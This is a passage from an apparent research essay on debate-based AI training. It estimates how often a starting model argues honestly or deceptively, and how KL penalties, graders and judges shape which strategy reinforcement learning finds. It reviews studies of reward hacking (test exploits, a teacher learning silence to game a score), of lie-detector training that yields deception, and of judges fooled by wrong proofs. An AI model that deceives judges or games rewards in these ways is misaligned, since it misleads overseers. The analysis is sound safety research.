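where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. This is the optimal policy for a single penalty of $\beta/t$. At β = 0.1, one round can multiply a strategy's odds by at most 22,000. Two rounds can multiply them by 485 million, and there is no limit as the rounds continue. Resets therefore remove any fixed bound on the distance from the original model, and developers who want one would have to measure that distance separately and stop training when it reached their limit.

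Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, among the projects that periodically reset the reference model. The ProRL paper reports that the KL penalty for diverging from a fixed reference could come to dominate the training objective and slow learning.

Resets guarantee that, on most questions, the model keeps producing the best response at least half as often as the base model did. The proof allows for some error in each round, but the full results for practical algorithms assume a simplified model with fixed features. The "best" response is the one with the highest reward, so if the judge gives the highest reward to a deceptive argument, resets preserve the model's ability to produce that argument.

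### Changing the prior and the reward

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the prior matters by changing it. They rewarded language models for producing a particular film quotation. They used unmodified models, versions with the prior raised by fine-tuning on a mixture of 20% the target and 80% other film quotations, and versions with the target's probability suppressed to almost zero. The reward was sparse. A response earned nothing without the exact quotation and up to 1 with it, with a deduction for extra words. The table gives the share of 10,000 responses that contained the target before and after reinforcement learning.

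| Model | Unmodified: before | After | Raised prior: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Qwen2-7B, with a prior of 3.5%, made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B, with a prior near 0.5%, reached only 10%, which Clay and colleagues count as a failure. The KL costs of always producing the target are 3.3 and 5.3 nats, so a gap of two nats separates near-perfect success from failure. These are different models, one four times the size of the other, but comparisons within a single model show the same pattern. Qwen3-1.7B learned the target easily once fine-tuning had raised its prior to 14%, while every suppressed version stayed at zero.

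They then tried a dense reward, which gave partial credit based on how few single-character edits would turn the response into the target. Qwen3-1.7B now reached 48.8%, even though near misses received almost as much reward as the exact quotation, which weakened the incentive to get it exactly right. The KL penalty in their training objective is therefore unlikely to have held the model back before. Qwen2-1.5B still reached only 7%, and models that started at zero stayed at zero.

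The second task, from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, was to count the integer pairs between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found the answer, 117, in 3.9% of attempts. Sparse reward raised this to 10.2%, and dense reward to 92.2%. The 3.9% prior wasn't enough for sparse reward here, even though 3.5% was enough for the quotation, so no single threshold separates the strategies training can find from those it can't.

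For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five milestones. Early milestones earned 0.05 each and the last one 0.25, to discourage the model being trained from stopping after the easy steps. The right answer earned 1. The answer 118, a near miss that comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. Solutions lost points for repeating themselves without making progress and for leaving out the final answer.

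Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough dense reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Their results support this for rare behaviour, but not for behaviour that is absent. The version with the suppressed answer never solved the problem, though its average reward rose to about 0.6. A response earns that much for 118, or for all five milestones followed by a wrong answer. Training may have converged on a response that earns partial reward, much as in coverage collapse.

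### A bias towards nearby solutions

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to leave a model close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO across dozens of settings, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their other abilities than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

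The divergence from the base model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in this forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged this divergence over the base model's outputs. Averaging over the trained model's outputs instead, as KL penalties do, accounted for 93% in the image experiment.

They then compared four training methods on the chemistry questions to find out why reinforcement learning moved the model less. Two methods used the model's own samples and two used fixed examples, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two methods that used the model's own samples reached a given accuracy with less divergence from the starting model. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

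Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under a pass-or-fail reward and some idealised conditions, training converges to whichever fully successful policy is closest to the starting model. If honest and deceptive arguments both always win, that policy keeps them in their original proportions. If the starting model argues honestly with probability 0.0001 and deceptively with probability 0.01, the trained model would produce 100 deceptive arguments for every honest one.

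Gradient steps can widen the gap further. In the proof, training keeps the successful samples and refits the policy to them, but the update rule in the section on coverage collapse favours responses that are already common. Let $w$ be the exponential of a response's score. If a response always wins, its $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $w^2$, so for two such responses the difference between their values of $1/w$ stays constant. With the same priors, and the failures spread over many responses, deceptive arguments outnumber honest ones by about a million to one by the time they make up 99% of the total. This again treats each strategy as a single response, which is most realistic when one early decision, such as how to open the argument, determines the rest.

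Training with a judge that gives random verdicts may still change the model's mixture of strategies. Clay and colleagues trained a version of the OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. Its outputs became slightly less varied, and its score on a standard mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved under similar training. Their explanation is that a model samples its most likely responses most often, so those collect the most reward by chance. Training then reinforces the model's existing habits, good or bad.

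### Sharpening or discovery

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more frequent or can also produce new behaviour. Qu (2026) describes both sides in *Primitives and Paths*. Yue and colleagues found that trained models beat their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base models often catch up when allowed many. Zhao and colleagues found that training amplifies patterns from the pretraining data. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to combine functions in ways they had never seen. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models and found gains even with many attempts.

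Qu argues that whether training finds a strategy depends on what the base model can already do, and tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Three small models learned to perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, with 64 attempts per problem. After identical reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% on a single attempt.

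According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. Having the separate skills wasn't enough for the other two models, but supervised examples of the combined task helped them a great deal. After 300 examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 19% of the test problems in one attempt, and reinforcement learning raised that to 87%. Reinforcement learning also raised the share it could solve within 64 attempts from 53% to 97%, so it did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

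The two sides may largely be describing different priors. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so in principle nearly any new behaviour is an old one made more frequent. In practice, it matters whether training samples that behaviour. Although the experiments used small models on an artificial task, the models resemble a debater that can perform every algebraic step but almost never assembles a complete proof. Such a debater might need only a few hundred worked proofs before reinforcement learning could take over. Without them, training is more likely to find a false argument that needs one unusual step than an honest one that needs five.

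### Which arguments earn partial credit

A debate judge can also give partial credit. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used votes eight times, so each extra vote for Alice's answer adds 0.125 to her reward, and training can reinforce an argument well before it wins reliably. It is unclear what kind of argument benefits, because a debate judge has nothing like the list of correct milestones that the model scoring the AIME solutions had for a single known problem.

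Plausible false arguments can probably improve in small steps, since a more confident tone might win one more vote and a better-hidden gap might win another. A rigorous argument with four of its five steps in place still has a hole, and if the critic points it out, the argument may do no better than a muddled one. This kind of judge therefore gives a dense reward for persuasion but a sparse one for rigour.

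A judge that gives credit for each sound step would reverse this. Training could learn the five steps one at a time, with about 10 samples for each, or 50 in total, while the false premise takes about 100 samples to appear once. But a false argument with four sound steps would also get most of the credit, just as the answer 118 does in the AIME problem. The correct answer to that problem still received more credit because the experimenters knew it. In a debate over a question that nobody can check, only the critic can take that credit away from the false argument.

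The critic has a similar problem, because a vague complaint may win a vote or two immediately, while an attempt at a precise refutation may win no extra votes until it identifies the exact step that fails. Partial credit could therefore teach the critic to make vague complaints long before it learns to find errors.

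## Measurements: how often the starting model argues honestly or deceptively

The priors in the earlier examples (for example, 0.0001 for honest argument and 0.01 for deceptive argument) are invented. Anyone who can sample from a model can estimate real ones by drawing many responses to a question, counting the share $p$ that use the strategy, and converting it to nats with $\log(1/p)$. These estimates may well be useful in practice, since Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that the frequency of a reward hack (a way of earning reward without doing the task) in the starting model can often predict whether reinforcement learning will bring it out.

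### From a count to nats

A strategy needs a definition that a grader can apply. For the competition problem, an honest response could be defined as one that reaches the right answer and justifies every step to an expert's satisfaction, and a deceptive response as one that reaches a wrong answer and persuades the judge. The second definition ignores intent, so it includes sincere mistakes. It also depends on the judge, so the prior for deceptive argument is higher when the judge is weaker.

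The samples have to come from the reference policy, with the same prompt and settings as in training. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) defines a question's hardness as the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of solving it. For rare solutions, hardness is close to $1/p$, so its logarithm is close to the KL cost. But hardness changes with the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The paper defines a question's overall hardness as its lowest hardness at any temperature, which would understate the KL cost if training measures divergence at another temperature.

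Suppose that 3 of 10,000 responses to the competition problem are rigorous. The estimated prior is then 0.0003, which gives a KL cost of 8.1 nats. The exact 95% confidence interval for the prior runs from about 0.00006 to 0.0009, which corresponds to a KL cost between 7.0 and 9.7 nats. A 14-fold uncertainty in the probability is therefore only a 2.7-nat uncertainty in the KL cost. With ten rigorous responses, the KL cost would be known to within about 0.7 nats either way.

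If none of the 10,000 responses is rigorous, the prior is probably below 0.0003 and the KL cost above 8.1 nats, but the sample can't give an upper limit on the cost. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample with no hits can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Those probabilities correspond to KL costs of 23 and 46 nats.

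### What grading errors do to the count

A grader that wrongly passes 1% of the other responses would add about 100 false hits to the 3 real ones. The apparent KL cost would then be 4.6 nats instead of 8.1. If the grader flags a share $m$ of all responses, recognises a share $s$ of the real hits and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the corrected prior is

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

This correction is too imprecise to help in the example, because the number of false hits varies by about 10 between samples and there are only 3 real hits. An error of 0.1 percentage points in $f$ would shift the count by another 10. Having an expert reread the 103 flagged responses is better. Missed hits matter much less, since a grader that overlooks half of the rigorous arguments raises the estimated KL cost by only 0.69 nats.

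Human experts make enough mistakes to affect these measurements. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges with olympiad experience mark 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. About a tenth of the proofs each went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them, which implies that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. The best model grader, GPT-5, matched the human verdict on 89.3% of a test set.

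Automatic graders can look more reliable than this when researchers compare average scores. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends that humans verify individual proofs. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. Such errors largely cancel in an average, but when nearly all proofs are wrong, nearly all the errors that matter are false hits. This grader sometimes mistook a fatal gap for a minor omission, and plausible false arguments rely on such gaps.

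### Strategies too rare to sample

For rarer strategies, researchers use importance sampling. They draw responses $y_1,\dots,y_k$ from a second model $g$ that uses the strategy more often, and weight each hit by how much less likely the reference policy was to produce it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}{g(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the response uses the strategy and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right answer for any $g$ that can produce every response the reference policy can.

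In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to harmful responses. They made the second model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations, which pushed it towards unsafe answers. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and any errors by the model that classifies the responses carry over into the estimates.

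*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need the second model. The procedure pauses generation at intervals, sorts the unfinished responses by how promising they look, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Each response carries a weight, and copying or dropping responses within a group leaves the group's total weight unchanged. The strategy's estimated probability is the total weight of the finished responses that use it. Bad sorting makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it. According to the paper, plain sampling may need around a million draws for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

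Importance sampling can be right on average even when nearly every individual estimate is far too low. EleutherAI, a research group, used it to estimate how often a model would exploit flaws in the tests for coding problems. At the first checkpoint of fine-tuning, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while plain sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. These rates correspond to KL costs of 19.6 and 8.1 nats. The importance sampling used openings written by a second model, and those openings reasoned about cheating from the start. But of the 56 real exploits found at a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5% contained no words related to cheating and appeared to come from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code.

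Estimates of deceptive argument could go wrong in the same way. If most persuasive false arguments begin as ordinary mistakes, an estimate that relies on a second model that has learned to plan deception will miss them, and will greatly overstate the KL divergence needed to reach deceptive argument. The EleutherAI result also gives some support to the idea that bad behaviour is easiest to reach by accident, although it concerns code and relies on a word search.

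Importance sampling gives an estimate of a probability that is never negative and is right on average, so the estimate can exceed ten times the true value at most 10% of the time. Adding 2.3 nats, the natural log of ten, to the estimated KL cost therefore gives an upper limit that holds at least 90% of the time, but the method gives no lower limit. This fits a remark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

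The KL cost of honest argument also has an upper bound. Qu proposes giving a model the first steps of a verified solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If the reference policy writes a particular careful opening with probability $e^{-9}$ and finishes it rigorously half the time, rigorous argument has a KL cost of at most 9.7 nats. The true cost could be far lower, because the model could begin in many other ways.

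### Correct solutions to hard problems

Studies of repeated sampling report how often a model solves a problem over many attempts, and we can convert that rate to a KL cost in nats. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. When the model tried each problem another 128 times, it solved about 19.5% of them at least once. If every problem had the same chance of success per attempt, that chance would be about 1 in 590, and the KL cost of always solving them would be 6.4 nats. The problems probably vary a lot, though. The model would also solve 19.5% if it had a 1% chance per attempt on 27% of the problems, with a KL cost of 4.6 nats each, and almost no chance on the others.

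The average KL cost depends on how many problems are nearly impossible. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the share of problems with a prior below $p$ shrinks as $p^{\alpha}$, the share still unsolved after $k$ attempts shrinks as $k^{-\alpha}$. The share with a KL cost above $L$ nats then falls as $e^{-\alpha L}$, so problems above any high threshold exceed it by $1/\alpha$ nats on average. If ten times as many attempts halve the number of unsolved problems, $\alpha$ is about 0.3 and the average excess is 3.3 nats. But the average number of samples needed is infinite whenever $\alpha$ is 1 or less. A moderate KL budget could therefore be enough for most hard problems even when no realistic amount of sampling would be.

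Qu's experiment with digit strings gives an estimate of how rare a strategy was before training found it. If Gemma-3-1B solved each of the 6 training problems (out of 2,000) only once in its 64 attempts, its pooled success rate before reinforcement learning was about 1 in 21,000, or 10 nats. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would yield half a success on average, so finding none isn't surprising.

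Most of these studies check only final answers, which tends to overstate how often a model argues well. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right about once in 1,000 attempts and would appear to have a KL cost of 6.9 nats, however rare its rigorous solutions were. On recent competition problems, Dekoninck and colleagues found that also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Even the larger drop adds less than half a nat to the KL cost. On problems where a model can guess the answer but rarely finds a proof, checking only answers could understate the cost by several nats.

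### Wrong proofs that pass

In the Open Proof Corpus, 43% of the proofs were correct. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those. Most failures therefore looked like attempted proofs, and a careless judge could accept some of them.

The corpus also allows a rough comparison of the two priors. In the test set for graders, 36% of the proofs were correct. If we pool all the problems, always writing a correct proof therefore has a KL cost of 1.0 nat. The published accuracies don't separate wrong proofs that a grader accepted from correct ones that it rejected, so the table assumes that each grader errs equally often on wrong and correct proofs. The last column gives the KL cost if every error was an accepted wrong proof.

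| Grader acting as judge | Accuracy | Wrong proofs accepted, as a share of all proofs | KL cost in nats | Lowest possible KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 6.8% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| o3 | 83.1% | 10.8% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 18.8% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 24.7% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

With a strong judge, correct proofs were several times as common as convincing wrong ones. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the two were about equally common, and convincing wrong proofs may have been slightly more common. The models writing the proofs were strong reasoning models from 2025, and the researchers chose problems so that models would solve about half of them. These figures therefore favour honest argument more than figures from very hard problems would.

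On harder problems, convincing wrong proofs can outnumber correct ones. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong proofs, this happens whenever the model solves the problem in fewer than about 9% of attempts. When it solves 1%, convincing wrong proofs make up 9.9% of its responses, and deceptive argument has a KL cost 2.3 nats below that of honest argument. This assumes that judges are equally easy to fool on hard and easy problems. Wrong proofs for very hard problems might be so muddled that fewer pass, or their mistakes might be harder to spot, so more pass.

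A judge related to the debater may accept more of the debater's mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested were worse at judging their own proofs than those of the other models. The o3-based grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* also made the most errors on solutions by o3. Developers who use a smaller model from the debater's family as the judge may therefore unknowingly raise the prior of deceptive argument.

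Deliberate deception doesn't necessarily persuade more often than accidental error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, told a model to defend wrong answers while a second model questioned it, and the second model rejected most of the defences. The test measured how well deception works when a prompt asks for it. This affects the reward for deception but not its prior probability.

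### Debaters who argue against their own opinions

The study by Carro and colleagues comes closer to measuring how readily a debater argues insincerely. They first established each model's opinions, then told it to persuade a judge and let it choose which side to defend. In one version, the prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who believed in taking the law into one's own hands. The models rarely abandoned their own position when the prompt didn't describe the judge, but all four did so much more often when it described a judge who disagreed with them.

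So the description made insincere argument much more common without any training. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched sides more often when they argued to the judge without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

To compare persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues had every pair of models debate all 145 questions, with each model defending both sides. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, this time without an assigned character. The researchers rated the debaters with the Elo system used in chess, giving each model one rating for arguments that matched its opinions and another for those that didn't. These ratings are the basis for the earlier result that all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

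This advantage may come from the judge's opinions rather than the debaters' sincerity. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question and chose the same position in 84.5% of them on average, whichever model defended it. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own opinions strongly influenced these verdicts. If the judge tends to share the debaters' opinions, models will win more often on the side they believe even if they argue both sides equally well.

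GPT-5 rated single arguments higher, including on their use of evidence, when a model argued against its own opinion, which fits that explanation. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate accounts, as it does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to language models. These results concern which arguments win and don't measure the KL cost of honest or deceptive argument.

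### When an untrained critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how useful criticism is before any debate training. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the same model, prompted as a critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the solver.

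Debate raised the macro-F1 of the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and hardly changed it in the other two. Macro-F1 averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. With a simpler prompt, one of the three gains was only 7 points. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as they did without debate.

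In all five pairings the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this can't explain why debate helped in only some of them. Debate helped only where the critic classified solutions better than the judge did from reading the solution alone. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, verified the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With only five pairings, the two causes are hard to separate from each other or from general ability.

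These critics already gave the right verdict on 76% to 91% of solutions, so the KL cost of always giving it would be below 0.3 nats on a pooled calculation. These rates are much higher than the 1% assumed for precise refutations in the earlier example of a proposer and a critic, but a critic can give the right verdict without a precise refutation, or simply by agreeing with a correct solution. Most of the critics' errors were failures to object to wrong solutions, so refutation is rarer than these verdict rates suggest.

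In a later version of the blog post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and reported that debate helped in five of eight pairings. They also found that judges often followed the critic whether or not it was right. On programming problems, the judge Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, although the questions on which critics fail are probably harder. If judges defer in this way, reinforcement learning could reward critics for confident objections to correct answers.

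A commenter on the post objected that a critic that is free to agree isn't a real opponent, and that the set-up is closer to an assisted grader. The team accepted that the set-up isn't adversarial. This is an advantage for measuring priors, because the critic's verdicts reflect which side the untrained model takes when nobody assigns it one.

### What a debater actually starts from

Many debaters and provers don't get that freedom. The prover in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) receives the problem, the correct answer and an instruction to make a verifier believe an incorrect solution. With this prompt, most of the reference policy's responses are presumably attempts at deception, however common or rare deception is in human text. A KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference policy on the same prompt, so it doesn't penalize changes that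 the prompt causes. If a model argues that the answer is 15 once in 1,000 attempts without the instruction and every time with it, the instruction produces a change that would take 6.9 nats of KL divergence to produce by training.

Assigning sides has the same effect. A debater that must defend the wrong answer can't argue for it honestly, so almost every response that follows the instruction will be misleading to some degree. The KL cost of a subtle deception compared with a clumsy one remains uncertain. If the debater can choose its side, as Alice does in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, honest and deceptive argument are direct alternatives.

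Small changes in wording can change how likely a model is to respond harmfully. Angell and colleagues paraphrased 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model. Phi-4 responded harmfully to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, with probability just under 1 in a million. The most effective paraphrase raised this to 19%, which reduced the KL cost of always responding harmfully from 13.9 nats to 1.7. That reduction is larger than almost any gap between honest and deceptive argument assumed in the earlier examples.

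Most debaters have also gone through chat training, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. This training makes some bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it. Angell and colleagues tested the chat model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. It complied with 1.6% of them when they took its single most likely response, and complied at least once with 74% when they drew 10,000 random samples per request. One success in 10,000 corresponds to 9.2 nats, so a fairly loose KL budget would allow harmful compliance with most of these requests.

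Chat training could raise or lower the priors on honest and deceptive argument. It may discourage conscious lying, but the models in the Open Proof Corpus that almost never admitted failing to find a proof had also been chat-trained. A prior measured on human text, or on a base model continuing that text, is therefore weak evidence about a chat model given a debate prompt.

### The missing comparison

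No published study appears to have measured how often a reference policy argues honestly and how often it argues deceptively on the same questions. A suitable study would use a few hundred problems with known answers that are too hard for the judge to solve. For each problem, the researchers would draw about 10,000 responses from the reference policy with the exact debate prompt, enough to estimate the KL cost of a 1-in-1,000 strategy to within 0.7 nats. They would repeat this for the base model, the chat model and any fine-tuned version, using several wordings of the prompt, some that assign the model a side and some that let it choose.

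A model could sort the responses first, and experts who don't know the judge's verdict would then check every argument that appears rigorous. The judge would read the wrong ones twice, once without a critique and once with a critique sampled from the untrained critic. The difference between the judge's verdicts would show how much of the deceptive prior remains when a critic responds. Experts would also need to record how often the critiques identify the actual error, since the share of deceptive arguments in the earlier game depended heavily on that rate.

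The researchers should convert each problem's priors to nats before averaging, so that easy problems don't dominate the result. For problems with no hits, they should report a lower limit in nats instead of dropping the problem.

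## Experiments with a known KL budget or penalty

No one has yet measured the priors of honest and deceptive argument directly, but experiments that fixed or varied the KL divergence and recorded how a model's behaviour changed give some indirect evidence. One team capped the divergence, another varied the penalty coefficient β, and a third used best-of-n sampling, whose divergence has a known upper bound.

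### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues followed their theorem about imitators with an experiment in which a "teacher" and a "student" hold a written conversation. The student is Mixtral 8x7B, a base model, which they left unchanged. The teacher is a network that takes Mixtral's internal activations as input and chooses its own next token. Each time the student finishes a reply, a small classifier scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and that score is the teacher's reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

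Cohen and colleagues first tried a KL penalty with a fixed β. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a β large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. One likely reason is that rewards add up over the episode. At the same β, a teacher that could collect 10 points in an episode could move about ten times as far from its base model in KL as a debater that can earn at most 1. The researchers therefore built a network whose KL divergence from Mixtral can't exceed a limit supplied as an input, and gradually raised that limit to 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

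With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, though one might expect it to become warm and encouraging. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, but it uses very few tokens, so many more scored replies fit into 256 tokens when both stay silent. Twenty empty replies would earn 10 points, while five delighted ones would earn at most 5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could not make that switch or keep the student silent throughout, but it used almost all of its budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

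Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, much as the rigorous argument's divergence in the earlier calculation came mostly in its opening. After several blank turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so the teacher then diverges little from it.

Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the episodes without raising the total KL budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation now came after the switch to silence. Even in the original episodes, the 20-nat budget averaged less than 0.08 nats per token of transcript, yet it didn't keep behaviour close to Mixtral's.

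When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the trained teachers, in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher and 88.7% with the 20-nat teacher. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%. When asked which transcript was more complex or unpredictable, it chose Mixtral's over the 20-nat teacher's 96% of the time.

The experimenters doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats. They infer that the 10-nat teacher is more than 10 nats from human text, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. This follows if the teacher is silent like this in nearly every episode. If it were silent in only half of them, the same conclusion would require such silence to occur in fewer than about 1 in 2 billion real conversations.

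One of the four 10-nat runs earned much less reward than the others, and the experimenters discarded it as insufficiently optimised. That is reasonable if the question is what a budget allows. But the discarded run had the same budget and rewards as the others, so it is also a small example of training failing to fully exploit a strategy that was within budget.

The experiment did not compare honest with deceptive argument, because the teacher's silence deceived nobody and the teacher had no honest argument to learn instead. How the divergence was distributed does carry over to debate, since a debater could presumably change its tone or format early on and then continue with little further divergence.

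### Varying the penalty when lies earn more

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a setting where deception was possible and earned more reward than honesty if it went undetected. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that there was one.

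The experimenters trained a lie detector on the model's internal activations, using 5% of the examples. They then simulated a labeller who can't spot lies unaided but penalises any that the detector catches. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an uncaught lie 2 and a caught lie −1. These points set the probability that the labeller would prefer one answer to another. The labeller preferred an uncaught lie to the truth with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. The same formula gives 12% for a caught lie, although the paper prints 5%.

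A reward model was trained on these preferences, and its scores were then used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The training included a KL penalty on the whole response, weighted by β. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of the trained model's answers were deceptive at β below 0.05, and the rate fell towards zero as β rose. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference.

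Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without sampling from the model. Deception stayed below 10% at every β, but they ran this sweep only with the detector that caught about 90% of lies, where β had mattered little for GRPO as well. Runs that varied only the detector are better evidence that the methods differ. With weak detectors, GRPO produced deception rates above 85%, while DPO usually stayed under 25%. Without sampling, DPO has less chance of finding the answers that earn the most reward. Lying may have been within the KL budget for both methods but easier to find with GRPO.

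### How honest the reference policy was

A tight penalty kept the model honest only because the reference policy was already fairly honest. It could have been less honest, because it was Llama fine-tuned for one epoch on the preferred answer from each pair, and some of those answers were lies. The labelling odds imply that lies made up about 32% of the preferred answers when the detector caught 68% of lies, and about 17% when it caught 91%.

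The fine-tuned model nevertheless did not lie often, whichever detector had influenced its training data. This surprised Cundy and Gleave, who suggest that one epoch on such noisy examples was too little for the model to learn the pattern. Before fine-tuning, Llama had lied in 22% of its answers. Many of those lies were trivial, or came in examples where, according to the background facts, outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie.

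If the reference policy told uncaught lies in 5% of its answers, raising that to 90% would require a KL divergence of at least 2.4 nats and an increase of 5.1 in the log-odds of lying. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.26 over the truth would be enough. The labels imply an advantage of 1, which would make more than half of all answers lies at any β below about 0.34.

At the default β of 0.1, an advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by 22,000. The best policy would lie almost all the time with either detector, unless uncaught lies were extremely rare in the reference policy. So the KL penalty can't fully explain why the model stayed mostly honest with the better detector. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that the reward model was trained on too few uncaught lies to learn that they earn more. In support of this, training the reward model on the true point values instead of the noisy preferences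 generally led to more deception with the same detector.

Honesty is also much easier in this setting than in a debate on a hard problem, because the truth is in the prompt and the model only has to repeat it. Rigorous argument about the competition problem is rare in the debater's reference policy, so the same penalty would make it harder to learn.

### A fixed divergence across model sizes

The same β can lead to very different KL divergences in models of different sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with a controller that adjusted β to keep the divergence near 0.15. They trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% in the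 smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

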